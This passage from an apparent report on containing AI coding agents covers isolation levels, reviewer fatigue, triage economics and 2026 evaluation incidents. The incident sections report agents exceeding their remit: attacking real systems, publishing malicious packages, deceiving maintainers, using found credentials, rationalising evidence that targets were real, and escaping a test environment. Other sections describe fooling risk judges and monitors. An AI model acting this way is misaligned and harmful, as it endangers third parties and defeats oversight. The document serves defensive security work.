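However, a role describes the agent's job and not the code it runs. Installing packages and running tests count as executing code whether the repository belongs to the developer's company or to a stranger. Read-only access isn't necessarily safe, because a ReportReader on a laptop could read SSH keys and pass them to a later step with network access. A Docker container may also be too weak for the riskiest role. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) argues that agents that run generated code need something stronger, such as gVisor or a lightweight virtual machine. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest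 that future software could enforce the link between roles and levels, but they don't test this idea.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. An agent can read files in the first, edit and test code in an isolated workspace in the second, and use networks, credentials and destructive commands in the third, where a person must approve each action. The tiers are hard to apply to the routine task of trying out a repository, because temporary package installation belongs to the second tier but normally requires network access, which belongs to the third.

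Banks also have to decide how much scrutiny each agent needs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes grading an agent by how many steps it takes between human checks, how much it can reach and how easily someone could reverse the harm. The grade is "the input that sets the required containment". If a harm would be irreversible and larger than the bank is prepared to accept, detecting or undoing it is not enough, and the agent must not have the permission that makes it possible. For a developer, a stolen key to a production database would be an example of such a harm.

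None of the three measures requires anyone to guess whether a repository is hostile, which is the hardest estimate to make. A developer can find out what an agent can reach much more easily than what a stranger intended. The disadvantage is that this approach gives the same isolation level to every repository the agent opens on that machine.

### Adjusting containment during the task

An isolation level that suits a task at the start may be wrong once the agent has read a stranger's web page or received a new key. *AgentKernel* (2026) criticises most sandboxes for treating a program as either inside or outside. It proposes recalculating the agent's permissions at every tool call, based on the agent's identity, where its inputs came from and whether untrusted material has affected its memory. An agent could then lose network access after reading a suspicious file but still be able to edit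 code.

*ClawSentry* (2026) adds up risk over a session, so an action is rated riskier when it follows several suspicious ones. Its most useful rule is that a later check, which uses a language model, can freely raise the first check's risk score but can lower it only with a separately validated clearance for that particular action. Some findings stand regardless of the later check's result. An attacker who fools the model therefore gains less than in a system where the last check decides the outcome.

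Permissions can also expire. PORTICO, a system covered in Rashidi's (2026) review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. In the routine task, an agent could have access to a package registry during installation and lose it before the tests start.

*Airlock* (2026) acts only after an alert, when it cuts off just the affected parts of a multi-agent system. In its main tests, it blocked every faulty action after the alert and preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more of the healthy work than other equally strict methods. The tests included agents controlling smart-home devices, where stopping the next action can prevent most of the harm. It would help less against a hostile install script, which can copy a key before any alert.

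The same limit applies to any system that tightens containment during a task, because tightening can prevent further harm but can't recall data that has left the machine. By contrast, a developer who starts with a microVM can still loosen containment later by moving the work to a process sandbox.

### How much human attention there is to spend

A judge that is unsure could refer the decision to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines how often it should do so. Turan collected 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored the rest.

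The guard couldn't reliably separate the safe actions from the others, so to let no dangerous action through unreviewed, it had to refer nearly all the safe ones to a person too. This was also close to the best policy under Turan's assumptions, under which running an action that deserved blocking was 50 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption. A lower ratio would favour fewer interruptions.

The labels are debatable. Turan asked a language model to label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three sets of labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but any judge of risk has to follow somebody's idea of what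 is acceptable.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. After n requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

`max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))`

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before fatigue sets in. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request and then loses two percentage points per request, reaching the minimum of 20% at the 65th.

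| Requests before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring fewer actions was safer because it left the reviewer fresher for the dangerous ones. Attackers also found it harder to hide a malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions, an attacker who added 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it referred 26%, no attack succeeded until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

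Turan acknowledges that these results come from an assumed fatigue curve, not from observing people. The curve also seems generous, because the simulated reviewer does better when exhausted than Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, when they refused only about 17% of clearly dangerous commands. The exact percentages in the table are therefore of little practical use, but the idea that attention is limited fits the experiment well.

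When the judge is unsure how risky a task is, falling back to a stronger isolation level is usually better than asking a person, because people get tired and the stronger level takes little more than a minute of a developer's time.

### What an imperfect judge is worth

Risk triage means sorting tasks by risk to decide how to confine each one. Suppose a judge sends suspicious repositories to the microVM and everything else to the process sandbox. Compared with always using the microVM, this saves the extra cost on every task sent to the weaker level, but loses L × (r_weak − r_strong) on each hostile task that the judge misses. With a catch rate of c and a false alarm rate of f, the net gain per task is approximately

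`(1 − f) × (C_strong − C_weak) − p × (1 − c) × L × (r_weak − r_strong)`

With a judge that has a catch rate of 89%, like Anthropic's classifier, and an assumed false alarm rate of 5%, triage saves 0.95 × $2 = $1.90 per task. If 1 task in 1,000 is hostile, the average loss from missed hostile tasks is 0.001 × 0.11 × $34,000 = $3.74 per task, so triage is worse than using the microVM every time. If 1 in 10,000 is hostile, the loss falls to $0.37 per task and triage is better.

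A judge with a 13.6% catch rate, like Anthropic's testers, does worse even if it never raises a false alarm. At 1 in 10,000, it saves $2 and loses $2.94. The table shows the net result per task compared with always using the microVM.

| Chance that a task is hostile | Judge with 89% catch rate and 5% false alarms | Judge with 13.6% catch rate and no false alarms | No judge, process sandbox every time |
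| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$1.84 | −$27.38 | −$32.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +$1.53 | −$0.94 | −$1.40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +$1.86 | +$1.71 | +$1.66 |

The better judge beats the microVM-only policy when fewer than about 1 in 2,000 tasks are hostile, and it beats the process sandbox when more than about 1 in 300,000 are. This range is wide, so a judge this good would be worth having for most developers.

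Nobody knows whether such a judge exists, because both catch rates were measured on commands, not repositories. The testers and the classifier each saw a single command that was clearly dangerous. Someone judging a repository has to find the hostile part among thousands of lines of code, or in a package that the repository will install later. The 5% false alarm rate is also a guess. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but some of those blocks are correct, and the classifier reviews individual actions rather than whole repositories.

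The calculation also leaves out the cost of judging. At 1 in 10,000, the better judge gains $1.53 per task, which pays for 55 seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour. If the developer has to wait for a scan of 80 packages, even a fast scanner like GuardDog costs more than the microVM.

### Why attackers aim for the weaker level

The catch rate is fixed in the formula, but attackers can lower it. In the example, the process sandbox lets through 90% of the possible loss and the microVM 5%, so a hostile repository does 18 times as much damage if the judge assigns it to the process sandbox. An attacker who knows what the judge considers safe therefore has a strong reason to make the repository look that way.

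How attackers make something look low-risk depends on how the risk is judged. If software from official publishers gets weaker isolation, attackers have more reason to take over a publisher's account, as they did with Red Hat's packages. If the isolation level depends on a step's role, attackers can plant instructions in the reports that a loosely confined agent reads.

If 1 task in 10,000 is hostile, triage is worthwhile only when the judge catches at least about 44% of hostile tasks. Existing detectors caught only about 13% of the malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues disguised. A judge with that catch rate would save $1.90 per task but lose $2.97.

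Attackers may also be able to test their attacks in advance. Codex's default review policy is public, so they can study it or try their work against a copy of the product. Publishing the policy also helps defenders find mistakes, and keeping it secret would offer limited protection because anyone can install the software. Inconsistent decisions make the attacker's task easier, since an attacker could keep trying until a version gets through. If a judge misses 11% of hostile repositories at random, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is about 90%. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases where Cursor's classifier might allow an action six times and block it four times, and tightened the policy to make it more consistent.

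Fixed rules don't avoid the problem. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers tested them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

The best protection is to limit what an attacker gains by fooling the judge. If the weaker level contains no credentials and only $500 worth of work, a missed hostile task costs at most $425 more than it would have in the microVM. Even if 1 task in 1,000 is hostile, using the better judge would save $1.90 per task and lose about five cents per task to missed hostile tasks.

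### A procedure that starts strict

These considerations suggest the following procedure:

1. Start at the strictest level where the task could reasonably work. For an unfamiliar repository, this means a microVM or rented machine with no valuable credentials and a short list of permitted hosts.
2. If something fails, find out which file, host or tool is missing and allow only that.
3. Lower the level only because of evidence that the code's author could not have supplied.
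4. Reassess when new code or credentials arrive, and end each exception when the work that needed it ends.
5. Record who lowered the level, why, for which version of the code and for how long.

Starting every task under strict isolation can capture most of the savings from triage with much less risk. Suppose the microVM adds an average cost of $2 per task, all from the 1 task in 25 that fails there and takes $50 worth of the developer's time to fix. If the better judge sorts every task in advance, and 1 in 1,000 is hostile, triage saves $1.90 per task but loses $3.74. If the developer starts every task in the microVM and consults the judge only about those that fail, triage still saves about $1.90 per task but loses only 15 cents, because the other 24 tasks in every 25 stay in the microVM.

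This assumes that hostile projects fail no more often than harmless ones. An attacker could make a project fail in a sandbox, hoping that the developer will move it to looser isolation. If every hostile project did this, the loss would return to $3.74. A failure should therefore lead to a specific exception, not a lower isolation level. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly advises users to "fix the boundary first" if too many routine actions need review, for instance by making one scratch folder writable.

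Evidence for lowering a level could be the repository's presence on the company's own list, or an independent review of the exact version. A polished description doesn't count, and neither does the agent's opinion after reading it, because an attacker may have written the description to make the repository look safe. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes agents that run scientific workflows, states the principle "Autonomy must follow evidence". Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own folders, but a person must approve every workflow they submit. Removing that approval for a class of action would require evidence that the agent performs it reliably without human correction.

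A record of successful runs is better evidence about agent error than about hostile code. After 300 runs without a mistake, a developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100, which may be enough if mistakes are easy to undo. But no realistic number of successful runs can rule out hostile code to the same standard, and past runs are little evidence about a package that someone compromised yesterday.

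Reassessment matters because permissions tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 21 products supported any way to narrow an agent's access after widening it. When Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025, they traced the incident to a sandbox configuration that gave a development task write access to production. A new dependency, key or model should prompt a reassessment, since each can change the risk even if the sandbox settings stay the same.

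The way Codex handles overrides is a good model for the last step. A user can approve one recently denied action for a single retry, but the approval doesn't cover similar actions, and the reviewer can still refuse. A record of who made each exception also helps when the person setting the rules makes a mistake. Rashidi notes that all the enforcement systems in his review assume an honest policy author and don't address errors in writing the policy.

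### One strong level for everything

The rival proposal is to use a strong isolation level for every task without judging its risk, so that an attacker can't persuade a judge to choose a weaker one. *SideKernel* treats the agent as hostile, whether because of a prompt injection or its own mistake, and always puts it in a microVM. Amazon already runs customers' code this way in its Lambda and Fargate cloud services. Similarly, Cursor gives each of its cloud agents a dedicated machine, and the agents never ask for approval.

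Startup time is becoming a weaker objection to sandboxing. *Readie* reports that a sandbox restored from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running system, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. At $100 an hour, that wait costs about one cent. A snapshot from one task often lacks the packages the next task needs, so *Readie* proposes a few snapshots that many tasks can share.

Undoing an agent's mistakes requires saving the system's state during the task, which can cost more. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured two existing virtual-machine sandboxes:

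| Method | Time to save the state | Time to restore it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| E2B | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| Copying the files and repeating the agent's actions | Not given | 14.2 seconds |

Saving after each of 50 commands in E2B would take 54 seconds. This delay matters only if somebody is waiting for the agent, in which case it costs about $1.49 of a developer's time, or about three cents per save. According to Rashidi, DeltaBox reduces both operations to less than ten milliseconds each, so 50 saves would take under half a second.

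Compatibility is a more persistent problem. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a system that uses a virtual machine for full isolation but switches to a container when the agent needs a graphics processor, because giving a virtual machine access to one would be too much trouble. This exception depends on a technical need that anyone can check, so a hostile repository can't trigger it just by looking trustworthy.

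Triage saves less as strong isolation gets cheaper, because even a perfect judge can't save more than the stronger level's extra cost. If the microVM cost only 10 cents more per task than the process sandbox, the better judge would be worth using only when fewer than about 1 task in 39,000 was hostile, and it would save less than 10 cents per task. For unfamiliar code, a strong default with a few specific exceptions therefore seems better than sorting every repository in advance. The default would still need sensible network and credential settings.

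People may also turn off an isolation level that interferes with their work. In a survey by *SideKernel*'s developer, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, and the obstacles included difficult set-up and sharing files with the host. The developer recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and a university, so the percentage may not apply to other users.

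In the example, the process sandbox prevents so little of the loss from hostile code that the microVM would prevent more even if only 11% of developers kept it on and the rest used nothing. If the process sandbox hid credential files and blocked network access, and so let through only 30% of the loss, the microVM would prevent more only if at least about three-quarters of developers kept using it.

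## When expert testers set the level and misjudge it

Developers often choose an isolation level while impatient to start work. Organisations that test what AI agents can do have specialists, written guidance and time to think before each test. Yet in 2026, agents tested by two of these organisations took harmful action against real targets on the internet. One organisation had connected its agents on purpose, while the other believed its agents were offline.

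### Separate ratings for tools, host and network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released a sandboxing protocol in 2025 alongside plugins for Inspect, its testing software. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the protocol classifies isolation on three axes. A team therefore has to answer three questions about each test:

- **Tooling:** Which tools can the model use, and can it execute code?
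- **Host:** How hard would it be for the model to escape or compromise the machine it runs on?
- **Network:** Which outside systems, including the internet, can the model contact?

Each axis has its own level instead of sharing a single label, so the rating still shows an open network when the virtual machine is strong. A short code records the levels. For example, *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) uses T0.H2.N2 for an operator who runs untrusted code, such as Python written by an agent, on infrastructure the operator trusts.

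AISI advises using a more secure sandbox when the model is more capable or the stakes are higher. It lets the senior person responsible for the test and the technical lead decide case by case. Its three plugins range from Docker containers, for getting started, to full virtual machines, for high-risk tests. The choice of plugin mostly determines how well the sandbox is isolated from the host machine, but the team still has to decide how much network access to allow.

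A single task can need loose settings on one axis and tight settings on another, as in a test that AISI researchers built with the University of Oxford. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put agents in a container with a known weakness and asked them to read a file outside it. The tooling had to be loose because an agent can't attempt an escape without running commands. The host isolation had to be tight, so the researchers placed the container inside a virtual machine that they expected to contain any escape. The agents also had internet access, which is harder to justify because the file was on the virtual machine.

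The right host level can change quickly. In the original tests, the best models succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle of five difficulty levels and never at the top two. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview did too well for the test to measure its limits. It could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 2.5 million for the earlier models, which may explain some of the improvement. The weaknesses were planted, so the result doesn't show that a model can escape from a well-maintained container. Still, a team that had chosen a container based on the earlier scores would have needed to reconsider within weeks.

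### What AISI had foreseen

When AISI announced the protocol, it was mainly concerned that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure. It was already running tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape, and was researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes. It had also considered that an agent might try to reach Inspect's code, which runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

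These risks are mostly to the tester's own systems. AISI could use the network axis to record the danger to everyone else, but somebody still had to judge how large it was.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, inside virtual machines that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do.

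In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious were attempts to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the people who could approve it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
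| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 looks far more dangerous than the rest in the table, and it probably was in this test, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence of safety, because 44 runs without an incident are compatible with a true incident rate of almost 7%.

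The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran.

The agents never broke out of their sandbox. The virtual machines protected AISI's systems as intended, while the open network left outsiders exposed.

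### Why AISI chose an open network

AISI says it gave the agents internet access to reflect what a capable human attacker could do and to let the agents download tools. It could have met the second need without open internet access, by installing the tools beforehand or allowing downloads from only a few hosts. If those hosts included GitHub, where many tools are kept, AISI would also have needed to block the agents from posting there, because the attempt on the open-source project took place on GitHub.

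Realism is a better argument for an open network, since an agent that can't look anything up may seem less capable than it is. But a realistic test doesn't have to let the agent contact strangers, and a test that measures attacks needs stronger limits than most. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except cyber ranges, even though the cyber ranges combined instructions to attack with disabled safeguards.

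Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing but, given the disabled safeguards, was not surprised by what followed. The criticism is partly hindsight, because AISI had never seen agents try to manipulate real people in this way. It is still mostly fair, because each choice that made the test dangerous was known before the test started.

AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The original judgement may have been reasonable at the time.

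### The other causes and the changes

AISI also blames the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and missing instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to misuse the internet or manipulate people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to wrongly believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its remit. Agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way, so the prompt can't be the full explanation. AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

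AISI is adding network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and it is auditing past tests for similar behaviour. It says containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

The most useful change is that internet access for these tests now needs a specific justification, which others can challenge, instead of being the default. The justification should also expire whenever the model changes, because a new model can be more or less dangerous than the last. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. By contrast, when Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30%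 for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Anthropic's agents were supposed to be offline

Anthropic's four incidents also happened during cyber tests with the usual safeguards switched off. They involved four Claude models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. This was because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

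The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the incident with the most serious impact, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed at the time. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs and found three incidents. That search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions either.

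Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the intended isolation had been in place. This is plausible, because the models used a connection that was already open and didn't have to get past any barrier. But an offline test isn't always safe, even if the team chooses a sensible isolation level and applies it correctly. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw.

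In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September it was more critical of the models, having found that they had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. The misconfiguration let the models reach outsiders, and that access led to harm because of how the models behaved. A tester can fix the misconfiguration directly but can't safely assume that the models' behaviour has been fixed.

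### Different mistakes need different checks

AISI chose to leave its network open, which was a misjudgement. Anthropic chose a sensible isolation level, but a misconfiguration put a different one in force. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws the same contrast between access given by mistake and access given deliberately.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
| :- | :- | :- |
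| Intended internet access | Open | None |
| Actual internet access | Open | Open |
| Mistake | Risk misjudged | Isolation misconfigured |
| Check that would have revealed it | A fresh review of what the newest models could do with the access | An attempt to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox |
| How it came to light | Security alert after about three days | Search of old transcripts, up to seven months later |

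Neither check would have revealed the other organisation's mistake. A connection test at AISI would have shown an open network, as everyone expected. Risk reviewers at Anthropic would have seen a plan for an offline test and reasonably approved it.

A review can also go wrong if the reviewers share the assumptions of the test's designers. Reviewers need to consider what the agent could do to people outside the organisation if it ignored its instructions. Trying the task first on a simulated internet would provide some evidence of this, although a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

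A connection test is simpler, but it has to run inside the environment the agent will use, and again after any change. According to Inspect's documentation, if a team supplies no configuration for Docker Compose, which sets up the containers, Inspect writes one that cuts off the network. A custom configuration replaces the whole file, including the network setting, and Docker then allows outbound internet access by default. Someone who only wanted to change a memory limit could therefore give the agent internet access by accident. There is no indication that this caused Anthropic's incidents, but the mistake would look much the same.

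METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes such choices more visible in its testing platform. Each task can have a "standard" or "strict" isolation level, and a strict task needs an explicit exception to use the internet. The exception can name particular hosts or allow all of them, so a "strict" task may still have unrestricted web access. But anyone who reads the file can see that someone chose to allow it.

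Monitoring an agent's actions can reveal either mistake, because it doesn't depend on what the team believed beforehand. To prevent the first harmful action, though, a monitor must be able to block actions as well as report them. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, and that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents tested. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

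The two kinds of mistake can also occur together. AISI misjudged the network and misconfigured some of its prompts. Anthropic misconfigured the network and also didn't specify in its prompts which systems the models could attack. Anthropic now concedes that a test containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk when it isn't, which may be why nobody checked the connection more carefully.

Misconfiguration also affects r, the share of a possible loss that gets through. In the earlier example, a properly configured microVM lets through 5% of the loss, while one with the developer's keys inside and an open network lets through 85%. If 1 microVM in 20 is set up in the second way by mistake, the average is

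`0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.09`

The microVM is still much better than the process sandbox, which lets through 90% of the loss, so the choice of level stays the same. But the loss that gets through the microVM has almost doubled, and nearly half of it comes from the few misconfigured microVMs.

### How far this applies to ordinary coding

These tests were very different from ordinary programming because the models were told to attack something, their usual safeguards were off, and some tasks were impossible to complete by permitted means. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing.

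The incident rates therefore can't serve as p for a coding task. They also differ widely. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 1 run in 12, while Anthropic's first search found serious incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The two organisations ran different tests and counted different things, and many of the runs Anthropic searched may never have gone online.

The testers' mistakes in choosing and applying isolation are much more relevant to developers. A developer who turns on the Copilot app's sandbox gets an open network by default, similar to the one AISI's testers chose. If Claude Code's sandbox fails to start, a developer may work without isolation while believing it is in place, as Anthropic's testers did. Developers also upgrade their models without reconsidering old permissions, and few have a security team watching for unusual traffic.

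Ordinary coding agents can also harm outsiders, for instance if they have permission to publish a package or post on GitHub. A developer who considers only what is on their own laptop would miss this risk, as AISI did when its sandbox protected its own systems but not other people's.

A member of the public and a security company involved in the incidents had to decide how to run a stranger's code, a decision much closer to the one in this report's routine task. During AISI's incident, the member of the public suspected that an agent's code was malicious and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of them was the security company's scanner, which installed packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from PyPI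 as safe to install. The scanner had access to credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

The security company had far more expertise than most developers and good reason to expect hostile code. But its scanner had to run the package to find out whether it was malicious, so keeping those credentials out of the scanner's reach would have protected the company better than recognising the package as malicious.

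Developers can borrow the simplest of the testers' checks. Before an agent starts, a short script inside the sandbox can try to contact a host that should be blocked and read a dummy credential file that should be hidden. If either attempt succeeds, the settings are wrong. If running the script by hand takes ten seconds, it costs about 28 cents of a developer's time at $100 an hour, and a tool could run it automatically for almost nothing. A clean result confirms that the chosen limits are in force, but they may still be the wrong limits.
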